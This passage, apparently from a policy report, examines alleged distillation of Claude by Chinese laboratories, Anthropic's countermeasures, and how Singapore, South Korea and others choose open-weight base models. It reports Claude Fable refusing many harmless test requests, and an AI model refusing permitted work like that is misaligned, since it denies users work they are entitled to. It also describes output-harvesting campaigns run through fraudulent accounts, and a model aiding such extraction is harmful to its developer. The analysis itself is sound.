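Eleven days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its answer) to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told American lawmakers about a larger campaign by operators linked to Alibaba, as Uren describes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists the figures Anthropic gave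 in September.

| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | 150,000 | – |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | 3.4 million | – |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | 13 million | – |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
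| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals can't be added. ThePrint reports that Alibaba's operators made nearly 3 million exchanges on the busiest days.

In its February post, Anthropic described its evidence but did not publish the underlying records. It wrote that account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

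These details make the general accusation credible, and OpenAI and Google have reported similar behaviour. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) says there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu.

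The exact volumes are less certain. Anthropic has to judge which requests were meant for training, and many Chinese programmers, students and professors also use Claude without authorisation. Some of the exchanges Anthropic attributes to Alibaba could be engineers getting help with their code. But Uren reports that Chinese model makers can also buy records of other people's conversations with Claude, which would not be included in a count of the makers' own requests.

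Anthropic competes with these laboratories and supports export controls on chips, so it also has an interest in arguing that their progress depends "in significant part" on American models. The exchange counts don't establish that degree of dependence.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model" (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's newest public model. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, thanked Kratsios and called such distillation industrial espionage, according to Shopifreaks (2026). Moonshot denied the accusation.

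Some researchers doubted the claim because, they said, Fable had been public only since 1 July, which left 15 days to collect its answers and train an enormous model. But Fable first came out in June, and WinBuzzer (2026) reported a dispute over its safeguards on 11 June. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that American export controls then took it offline for more than two weeks. Moonshot could therefore have had access to Fable for perhaps three weeks before it launched K3.

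Nobody could train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch in three weeks, so Fable could not have been the source of most of K3's training. But three weeks would have been enough to collect material from Fable for a last round of fine-tuning. At Moonshot's average rate from May to July, three weeks would yield about 5 million exchanges, and DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only 800,000 examples. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models for longer.

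Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model (Fable belongs to the Mythos series). This is compatible with Kratsios's claim, but it doesn't show how much the answers improved the student model, which outsiders would need to know to judge how much Fable contributed to K3.

It isn't clear that Moonshot broke any law, even if the accusation is true. Chan and O'Brien report that the administration called the methods "covert" but not necessarily illegal. Fortune (2026) wrote in February that Anthropic had accused the three laboratories of violating "corporate law", but the statement it quoted refers only to Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. Toner likewise treats the conduct as a breach of contract. She adds that a court could regard distillation as acquiring a trade secret by improper means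 if it lets a company recreate a competitor's training data.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard. In its statement, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry pointed to the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases. It also claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, without naming any. CSET notes that the ministry rejected the charge against Chinese companies while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. Those positions are compatible only if Chinese companies distil models other than the American ones.

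### Anthropic's countermeasures

Anthropic at first responded to suspected distillation of Fable by altering the model's answers without telling the user. Researchers complained that this could distort their tests of the model. Anthropic apologised in June and began visibly redirecting suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

In October, Anthropic reported much better results from new limits on access to Claude's reasoning and from improved detection. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a 10- to 100-fold reduction in extracted reasoning, which is the same range.

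The measures required some developers to update their software, and the detection system can block harmless requests, though Anthropic puts the rate below one in a thousand. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) adds that the company gave up some revenue, since distillers pay for at least some of their use.

Anthropic describes its evidence as early, and the company can measure only what it detects on its own service. A laboratory that loses access to Claude may turn to GPT or Gemini, so Anthropic has asked other American companies to adopt similar defences.

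Anthropic's other argument for these defences is that a distilled model can acquire dangerous abilities without the teacher's safeguards. It alleges that Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. The Chinese models tend to refuse fewer harmful requests. On FORTRESS, a test of such refusals, Kimi K2.5 scored 54.1% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 36.0%, compared with 96.0% for Claude Fable 5, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.2%, less than Zhipu's GLM-5.2 at 71.3%, so a low score isn't a reliable sign of distillation. Fable also scored 55.1% on the test's harmless requests, far worse than the others.

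### What Inkling took from Kimi and DeepSeek

The best-documented American use of Chinese models' outputs is in Inkling, an open-weight model that Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines released on 15 July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion for each token. The company trained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, so it is not a derivative of a Chinese model.

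After Inkling's general training, Thinking Machines Lab began fine-tuning it on synthetic data from "open-weights models including Kimi K2.5", a Chinese model, according to the company's announcement. This gave Inkling examples to imitate before reinforcement learning, which used more than 30 million attempts at tasks. The company says this first round of fine-tuning used a small fraction of the computation. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) places the Kimi data in the "final training phase", which is correct if that means everything after general training, though the data was used at the start of that phase.

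Inkling's design also borrowed from China. Its division into experts largely follows DeepSeek-V3. Each of Inkling's expert layers has 256 specialised experts, six of which process any given token, and two more experts that process every token. Thinking Machines could learn this design from DeepSeek's published work without using its weights or outputs.

Inkling and Kimi K2.5 score close to each other on several tests. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software faults, Inkling scored 77.6% and K2.5 scored 76.8%. But on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, Inkling led by 63.8% to 51.3%. A model can evidently overtake the one whose outputs it learned from if it gets much more training. These scores can't show how much the Kimi data contributed, because Inkling's developer has not published a version trained without it.

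Thinking Machines names Kimi in its announcement, but its model card and *Training Data Documentation* refer only to synthetic data in general. If other American companies publish only documents this general, outsiders will not learn which models they used.

Few other companies have disclosed anything similar, though Harvey used Kimi K2.6 as a grader. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* claims that Western laboratories use Chinese models as teachers, but Inkling is its only named example. The practice may well be common, but public evidence doesn't confirm the ministry's claim of "many".

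Sequoia points out that an American start-up may not train a competing model on Claude's answers but may train one on Kimi's. If Moonshot did train Kimi on Claude's answers, the start-up can lawfully get some of Claude's ability through the Chinese model.

### How much distillation could explain

Lambert estimated how much training text Anthropic's February figures represented. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Lambert helped to train Olmo 3, an American open model, with a fine-tuning set of about 20 billion tokens, and considers ten times that amount reasonable. The two Chinese companies could therefore have improved their models meaningfully. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to at most 4 billion tokens, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect.

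The later figures weaken that reassurance about DeepSeek, because its recorded use in two weeks of July was 80 times the earlier figure. On Lambert's assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Probably only a small part of these tokens was useful for training. Developers often use a model to clean or sort large amounts of existing text and keep little of what it writes, and a coding agent may need dozens of requests to finish a single task.

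MiniMax's rapid switch to the new Claude is good evidence that its engineers valued the data. The data's value also depends on where in training it is used. A laboratory with a good base model may still find it expensive to teach that model to use tools, plan long tasks and recover from errors. Examples from Claude can eliminate much of the experimentation this requires, and Anthropic says the campaigns concentrated on these abilities.

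Sequoia's narrower claim is easier to defend. It argues that distillation may account for only a small share of a Chinese model's total ability but a larger share of its lead over American open models, whose makers can't lawfully train on GPT or Claude outputs. Sequoia is an investor, and it wants the closed American labs to sell Western companies the right to do so.

Inkling is a partial test of this argument, because Thinking Machines did have a capable teacher model, Kimi K2.5. Inkling still scored below Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on every reasoning and coding test that Thinking Machines published. But Kimi K2.5 was a weaker teacher than the newest Claude, and Thinking Machines used it only briefly.

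Whatever Moonshot learned from Claude's answers, it had to engineer and test parts of its Kimi models itself. Kimi Team (2025) reports training the Kimi K2 base model on 15.5 trillion tokens, nearly 40 times the upper estimate of what Moonshot and MiniMax together took from Claude. The team also modified Muon, an optimiser (the rule by which training adjusts the weights), to keep training stable. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), on the next version, describes a way to split a task among several agents working at once, which reduced waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5.

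Reinforcement learning also limits what a teacher model can supply, because the student has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computation, and Lambert judges that Chinese laboratories do this part very well. A teacher can still help by setting problems and grading answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, so distillation and reinforcement learning are less separate than Lambert's argument implies.

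Training on another model's answers can even make a student model worse, and finding out which answers help is itself a research problem. Toner concludes that distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies keep up. She also warns against assuming that original research is the only other explanation, since companies can lose secrets through hacking and when employees change jobs.

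On this evidence, distillation probably saves Chinese laboratories time in the last stages of training, especially for coding agents, but it can't account for their ability to build large models. Any estimate of how many months it saves would be a guess, because the public figures measure how much the laboratories queried American models, and nobody has published how much their own models improved as a result.

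### What would separate the two explanations

Moonshot could settle the question for its own models by fine-tuning one base model twice, with and without Claude's answers, and then giving both versions the same reinforcement learning, but it has no reason to publish the results. American academics could run a smaller test on an open base model, since AI companies largely accept distillation for research that doesn't lead to a competing product.

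Anthropic's October measures provide another test. If Chinese laboratories depended heavily on Claude, models trained after the measures should fall further behind, especially in the skills that distillers wanted. Suppose Chinese models had been seven months behind in both agentic coding and mathematics, and a year later were eleven months behind in coding and eight in mathematics. The lag would have grown by three months more in coding than in mathematics, and that difference would be a rough estimate of how much access to Claude had helped. If both lags stayed at seven months, original engineering would look much more important.

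The result will be hard to interpret because the United States tightened other restrictions soon afterwards. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that a Commerce Department rule in November added to the pressure on Chinese developers, who were losing access to both chips and American models. A chip shortage could slow progress in coding more than in mathematics even if distillation had contributed nothing, since training on long agent tasks takes more computation. Comparing laboratories that had similar chips but had relied on Claude to very different degrees would help.

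## Singapore, South Korea and other third countries: whose weights they build on

Governments and companies outside the United States and China can build on open-weight models from either country. Singapore's national programme uses models from both. South Korea's government wants domestic companies to train their own weights, and in January 2026 it removed a leading contestant from a national competition for reusing parts of Qwen.

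### Singapore's SEA-LION

AI Singapore, a state-funded research programme, makes SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asia. Work began in 2023, when most models were trained mainly on English and handled languages such as Burmese and Khmer poorly. Singaporean minister Tan Kiat How put the budget for SEA-LION and a second model family at S$70 million (about US$54 million) in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (Tan, 2025). He added that SEA-LION was not a frontier model competing on global leaderboards.

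AI Singapore trained only the first version of its SEA-LION models from scratch. Its *Southeast Asian Languages in One Network* lists the base models for versions 1 to 4, and Montalan (2026), a member of the team, lists those for version 4.5.

| SEA-LION version | Base models | Makers of the base models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | AI Singapore |
| 2 | Llama 3 | Meta |
| 3 and 3.5 | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | Meta, Google |
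| 4 | Gemma 3, Qwen3, Apertus | Google, Alibaba, Swiss public institutions |
| 4.5 | Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 | Alibaba, Google |

AI Singapore released the first Qwen version of its models in November 2025. It stopped using Llama for its main models but kept building on Gemma, so it added a Chinese supplier without giving up American ones. Headlines such as TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) left out the continued use of Gemma.

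AI Singapore seems to choose base models on technical grounds. William Tjhi, its head of AI, earlier preferred Gemma because its tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, suited the region's languages better than other tokenizers did, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*. Qwen3 probably appealed to AI Singapore because it was trained on 119 languages and dialects. Mark Pereira, who runs AI Singapore's partnerships, described a "multi-architectural strategy" that the team planned to expand, according to Thian's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*.

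The first Qwen version shows how much a third country can save by building on existing weights. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens, and the Singapore version received a further 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM* (2025). At six operations per parameter per token, the original training took about 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations and the regional training about 1.9 × 10²². At the rental rates assumed earlier for Llama, the original training would cost roughly $25 million and the regional training $70,000. Training an equivalent base model would have used nearly half of the budget for both model families, before any spending on staff or failed attempts.

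Alibaba also supplied engineers to help with the later stages of training, while AI Singapore prepared the regional data and tested the result. A 4-bit version of the model, with about 16 gigabytes of weights, can run on a good laptop.

### How well the Singapore models perform

AI Singapore tests models on SEA-HELM, its own collection of tasks in Southeast Asian languages, including translation, reasoning and cultural knowledge. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that version 3 had the best results among models that support these languages. The team built version 3 from Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, continuing the general training of both on regional text and then fine-tuning them.

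In November 2025 Alibaba announced that the Qwen-based version 4 ranked first on SEA-HELM among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. The Gemma-based version 4 ranked fourth of 55 models overall and first for Tamil and Filipino, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. Each company was advertising its own base model, and the rankings may cover different dates and competitors, so they don't establish which base is better. They also don't show how much the regional training added, because that would require the scores of the unmodified Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 on the same tasks.

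For SEA-LION version 4.5, released in May 2026, AI Singapore trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to match the output probabilities of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, according to *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*. AI Singapore could read those probabilities because it had the larger model's weights, so it could not have used this method with a closed model.

The programme also taught local scientists and engineers to build and fine-tune models and produce datasets, according to a written answer to Parliament from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI, 2026). The ministry named the Monetary Authority of Singapore and Indonesia's GoTo Group as users but gave no usage figures. Thian reports that SEA-LION has helped migrant workers from different countries with legal disputes in Thailand.

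### What South Korea counts as a domestic model

South Korea started its national foundation model project in June 2025. It aimed to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The science ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage, and lent them graphics processors. The ministry planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained.

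The ministry allowed teams to use open-source code and published designs, but they had to start with newly initialised weights and do the training themselves. Fine-tuning a foreign model did not qualify, Digital Today reports. Under this rule, the many Chinese fine-tunes of Llama would have been ineligible in 2023, but 01.AI's Yi would have qualified because it copied only Llama's architecture.

Around the new year, critics accused three of the five teams of reusing Chinese work. The first target was Upstage's Solar Open 100B. Ko Seok-hyun, who runs another AI start-up, suggested on GitHub that it derived from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air, citing similarities between the two models' layer-norm weights. These weights rescale the numbers that pass between a model's layers. They typically start at 1, and many stay fairly close to it.

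That makes them a poor fingerprint. A common way to compare two lists of weights, a and b, is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Two models trained separately could look almost identical by cosine similarity. For example, the weights 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the weights 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, although the two lists don't rise and fall together. Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average before comparing them, gives −0.5.

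Upstage showed training logs and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) at a public session in Seoul on 2 January 2026. KoreaTechDesk reports that Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented them as proof of independent development. According to NewsSpace, Ko apologised and accepted that layer-norm similarity alone could not support the accusation. Logs and early checkpoints are much better evidence than a similarity score because they show the weights developing from a random start.

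SK Telecom's A.X K1 drew criticism for resembling a DeepSeek model. The company replied that the similarity was in the code for running the model. The ministry's experts faulted both Upstage and SK Telecom for how they credited other people's work, but considered this an ethical shortcoming and let both teams advance.

### Why Naver lost its place

Naver's case was different because it had used Alibaba's weights. To handle images and sound as well as text, its model used encoders from Alibaba's Qwen, which are separate networks that turn an image or recording into numbers the language model can use. The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* reports that critics found Naver's vision encoder matched Qwen's by both cosine similarity and Pearson correlation. Naver had disclosed the reuse in its technical report.

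Naver replied that an encoder was a replaceable tool and that it could substitute its own. The ministry was not persuaded. In a briefing transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*, Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that external encoders were common in development, but objected that Naver had left the encoder's weights frozen instead of training them further. He said the minimum requirement was to train a model directly "rather than free-riding on someone else's training experience".

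Naver's scores alone would have been enough for it to advance, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation*. The ministry allotted 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to expert assessment and 25 to user feedback, and only NC AI would have been eliminated based on total score. Naver explained that it had its own encoder, but too late for the explanation to be considered.

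The decision makes sense if the purpose was to teach Korean companies to train every part of a model, but less sense as protection against China, because a frozen encoder on a Korean server sends nothing to Alibaba. Some commentators worried that Alibaba might revoke the licence, but Qwen's usual licence, Apache 2.0, grants copyright permission irrevocably. Naver could also have replaced the encoder for much less than the cost of a new language model, though it would have had to retrain the connection between the new encoder and its existing language model.

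The ministry tightened its checks for the second round. Money Today (2026) reports that the category covering independence and usability was worth 15 points, up from 10. In August the ministry eliminated Motif Technologies, a start-up that had joined after the first round, and kept LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. Motif had ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one of the benchmarks. Since the ministry did not publish the total scores, outsiders can't tell whether independence, usability or something else decided the result.

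By then the government was also reconsidering the project. It still expected to choose two finalists in February 2027 but was planning a separate programme for frontier models, with 4.7 trillion won from March, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. That is more than twenty times the roughly 200 billion won that has supported the existing project.

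### What Korean developers choose

Korean developers outside the project have moved towards Qwen quickly. In a study for the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea, business professor Choi Seong-jin examined 1,845 derivatives that Korea-linked accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* (Moon, 2026) reports the results.

| Maker of the base model | Share in 2023 | Share in January–August 2026 |
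|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.2% | 49.3% |
| American | 79.5% | 35.9% |
| Korean | – | 14.9% |

Qwen alone had 864 derivatives, compared with 171 for LG's Exaone, the most popular Korean base. Most of the change was recent, since the Chinese share was still 22% in 2025. The Korean share is not a fair measure of the national project, because developers had little time to build on its second-round models before the count ended. The count also leaves out any models that Naver's and LG's business customers keep private.

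Price is part of the attraction. One Korean user told Moon that Qwen and DeepSeek were used mainly for products with heavy traffic. Lee (2026), in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, reports that the Rockbridge study found output from Chinese models was priced at about one thirty-fourth of the rate for comparable top models, but a full benchmark run cost about a quarter as much. If output made up the whole bill, the Chinese models would have used about 8.5 times as many tokens on the same tests. A company that compared only listed prices would overestimate its saving.

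The study also surveyed 102 small and medium-sized companies, and 80.2% named data leaks as a worry about Chinese models. Companies that run the models themselves largely avoid this risk. An industry official quoted by Lee was more concerned about sanctions or sudden licence changes, which could disrupt a business even if its data never left Korea.

American suppliers are competing for the same customers. In March 2026 Reflection AI, an American start-up backed by Nvidia, agreed with the Korean retail group Shinsegae to build an AI data centre in South Korea, in line with Washington's efforts to export American AI. Reflection released its open-weight model Beam in October. The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed startup Reflection unveils open-weight AI model said to rival China offerings* (2026) reports that Beam is said to be comparable to Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning. A model like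 Beam could reduce a Korean company's risk of American sanctions, but as a foreign base it would not meet the ministry's definition of a domestic one.

### Japan, the Emirates and Europe

Japanese companies have switched base models much as AI Singapore did. ELYZA, a Tokyo company in the telecoms group KDDI, fine-tuned Llama 3 for Japanese in 2024 and released a reasoning model built on Qwen in 2025. CyberAgent, an advertising and games company, took the Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, trained it further in Japanese, and released it in January 2025, a week after R1. Two Chinese companies had already done the expensive training, so CyberAgent could concentrate on adapting the model to Japanese.

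In Abu Dhabi, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the technology company G42 released K2 Think in September 2025. They built it on Qwen2.5-32B, which they fine-tuned on long worked solutions and then trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. To answer a question, the system writes a plan, makes three attempts and picks the best. Its developers claimed that it matched much larger models in mathematics, but researchers at ETH Zurich called the comparison unfair, partly because the other models were tested without these steps.

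An Emirati university built K2 Think on the weights of Qwen, a Chinese model, and ran it on chips from the American company Cerebras. The university soon switched to its own 70-billion-parameter base model for the second version, released in January 2026.

By Lambert and Brand's count, 58% of new derivatives in January 2024 were built on European models, presumably nearly all from Mistral. By February 2026, the share had fallen to 4%. The count classifies derivatives by who made the base model, so European developers may have published as many derivatives as before but built them on Qwen.

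AI Singapore built one of its version 4 models on Apertus, a small Swiss model from two universities and the national supercomputing centre. Besides the weights, the developers of Apertus published its training data and methods, which Google does not do for Gemma or Alibaba for Qwen.

### Estimates of DeepSeek use by country

The best-known country figures for DeepSeek come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also estimated that DeepSeek use in Africa was two to four times the level in other regions.

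Microsoft bases its adoption estimates on anonymised records of activity on its own software and adjusts them for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The adjustment matters most where Microsoft has the least data. In a country where most people go online by phone, for example, the estimate for the whole population may be based on a small number of Windows users.

The estimates are also a poor measure of open-weight use, because they include people who only use DeepSeek's free app and may miss organizations that run R1 on their own servers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in Belarus, Cuba or Russia, so DeepSeek's high shares there partly reflect a lack of competition. The African figure is better evidence of what users choose, because American chatbots are available in most of the continent. DeepSeek's advantage there is probably that it is free.

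### Whether the supplier gains influence

Open models could give a country soft power, which is influence gained through attraction, without threats or payments. Engineers who learn on Qwen are likely to choose it again, and their employers may then rent Alibaba's cloud. A ministry that receives free technical help may come to trust the company and the country behind it. A model also comes with its maker's political limits, as R1 did on Taiwan, and a school or newspaper that builds on it may pass them on without noticing. In 2024 Clegg made a similar argument for American models, comparing Llama to Android.

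Singapore provides some evidence for the milder parts of this argument. Leslie Teo, who leads AI Singapore's model work, praised the collaboration in Alibaba's press release, and Alibaba could present itself as a partner of a respected government. Alibaba also benefits in a more practical way, because AI Singapore publishes much of its regional training data, which Alibaba's engineers can use to improve the next Qwen in Malay or Thai. Google's engineers can use the same data for Gemma.

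The usual reply is that a model's maker has very little control over those who have downloaded its weights, because it can't withdraw them. AI Singapore can also replace the base model. Its datasets and tests work with any base model, and repeating the regional training would cost a small fraction of what building a new base would. It has already stopped building on Llama, and the Emirati team has stopped building on Qwen.

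Europe's experience also counts against the idea that supplying base models gives a country lasting influence over their users. In early 2024, a large share of the world's developers were building on European models. Within about two years nearly all of them had switched to other models, and Mistral had no way to keep them.

However, a base model is easy to replace only while good alternatives exist. A model that a government downloaded in 2026 will fall behind, and the government will then depend on somebody's next release. The Business Times' *China's top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models* (2026) reports that Alibaba released its newest flagship without weights in November, amid signals from Beijing about the risks of AI. China could therefore affect third countries by slowing its companies' open releases, even though it can't withdraw old ones. South Korea's insistence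 on domestic training offers some protection but is expensive. Singapore relies on having several suppliers, which costs less but would fail if American and Chinese companies both closed their best models.

Influence through a model's answers is harder to judge, because a user may not know that a different base would have answered differently. AI Singapore is well placed to test for this influence because version 4 includes a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 32 billion, both trained for the same region. Researchers could ask both models and their unmodified bases the same questions about the South China Sea in Vietnamese, Filipino and Malay. If the Qwen version still favoured Beijing's claims after the regional training, changing the server or the model's name would not have been enough to make it independent.

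## Measures to redirect the flow: new American releases and restrictions on both sides

To reverse China's lead in open-weight models, American companies and the US government have tried since the summer of 2025 to release better models and to make Chinese ones harder to use. Meanwhile, China's government has proposed limits on what its own laboratories send abroad.

### The case for American open models

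On 4 August 2025 Nathan Lambert launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) with an essay reprinted in Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*. His main argument was that scientists develop new training methods on models they can take apart, and American scientists were increasingly using Qwen for this. The ten highest-ranked open models on LMArena (now Arena) were all Chinese. Lambert expected researchers and businesses to adopt the best models, and the makers of those models to gain influence.

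Lambert attributed the decline to American dependence on Meta rather than to Llama 4 itself. China had at least five laboratories releasing open models at least as good as the best American one, while the United States relied on a single company, so one poor release could end its lead. Lambert therefore wanted at least one American laboratory, and preferably several, to train open models on more than 10,000 leading graphics processors. At $2 per chip-hour, renting that many for a year would cost about $175 million. DeepSeek V3 cost only about $5 million to train, but Lambert called that figure a misleading guide to the cost of developing such a model, because a laboratory also needs chips for experiments.

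Lambert used "truly open" to mean more than open-weight. Ideally, the maker would also publish its training data, code and copies of the model saved during training. The random-reward experiments on OLMo 2 support this part of the argument because they depended on such copies. The argument about influence is weaker, since Mistral and Llama each led in derivatives and then lost most of their share within about two years.

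The White House had endorsed open models twelve days before the essay. It wrote in its AI Action Plan, quoted by FedScoop (2025), that America needed "leading open models founded on American values" because such models could become standards in business and research worldwide. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the support unexpected because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared. A year earlier, NTIA had only advised against restricting open weights for now. The plan made leading open models a national goal but left developers to decide whether to publish their weights.

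### gpt-oss, Nemotron and the gap in downloads

The day after Lambert's essay appeared, OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. They fall short of Lambert's standard because OpenAI did not release the training data or the versions from before fine-tuning. By 23 May 2026, the 20-billion-parameter model had 68.3 million downloads and the larger one had 37.8 million, which is exceptional for a model of its size.

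Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models for a different reason. It sells chips, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that the company benefits from every additional model that creates demand for them. Nemotron had 30.7 million downloads between August 2025 and 27 March 2026, compared with 14.8 million for the Allen Institute's OLMo and 8.6 million for IBM's Granite.

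Lambert and Brand put total downloads for these newer American entrants at about 56 million, compared with 942 million for Qwen. This comparison overstates the gap because the American figure covers eight months and excludes OpenAI, while Qwen's covers its whole history. Qwen had 325 million downloads at the start of September 2025 and gained about 617 million in the following six months. The other figures below cover similar but not identical periods.

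| Models | Downloads gained | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | About 617 million | September 2025 to March 2026 |
| Llama | About 152 million | September 2025 to March 2026 |
| OpenAI | 79 million | July 2025 to March 2026 |
| Newer American entrants | About 56 million | August 2025 to March 2026 |

On this basis, Qwen gained about eleven times as many downloads as the newer entrants, or four to five times as many if OpenAI is included among them. Llama gained more than OpenAI and the newer entrants combined, although Meta had stopped updating it. Some of Llama's downloads must be automatic traffic from old software, but its lead fits Interconnects' judgement at the start of 2026 that the West was not close to replacing it.

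A better model does not always get more downloads. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, fixed 56.2% of the software faults in a test by the US government's AI testing centre, while gpt-oss fixed 42.6%. Yet a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% of the downloads that gpt-oss had a month after its own. Kimi K2 Thinking is far too large for an ordinary computer, whereas the smaller gpt-oss model runs on one good graphics card. American makers can therefore win many users with models that are convenient to run, even if those models are not the best.

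Chinese developers can use all of these American models, but there is little evidence of how much they do. The best evidence comes from Dunivin's survey of research papers, in which scientists at Chinese institutions still chose some non-Chinese open models in 2026. These were probably mostly Llama and Gemma, since gpt-oss was rare in papers worldwide. The newer American releases had barely appeared in Chinese laboratories' published work by mid-2026.

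### Meta's return and the government's own models

Meta, the company Lambert had relied on most, initially moved away from open releases. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark with closed weights and offered API access only to selected partners. Fortune (2026) called the model more proprietary than rivals' paid models.

Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters. Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, without the naming rule or the limit on large users that applied to Llama. According to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*, the company also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a larger model it had launched as a closed product five days earlier. Zuckerberg wanted American open models to be "the best globally" (Fortune, 2026) and asked for looser American rules on their training data, but he supported continued controls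 on chip exports.

Meta kept the promise on 15 October. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Meta presents it as a model for Apple's most powerful desktop computers, but even at 4 bits per weight it takes up about 408 gigabytes. Most users will probably use it through a hosting service, and few will fine-tune it. The title compares it only with other American models, so Meta was apparently not claiming to have overtaken the best Chinese ones.

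By then Meta was one of several American makers of large open models, much as Lambert had asked. Thinking Machines had released Inkling in July, and Reflection AI had released Beam, with 501 billion parameters, earlier in October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Nvidia had invested about $800 million in Reflection and was discussing a larger role. The download and derivative counts mostly end before these releases, so it is too early to tell whether the new models have won users back from Qwen or Kimi.

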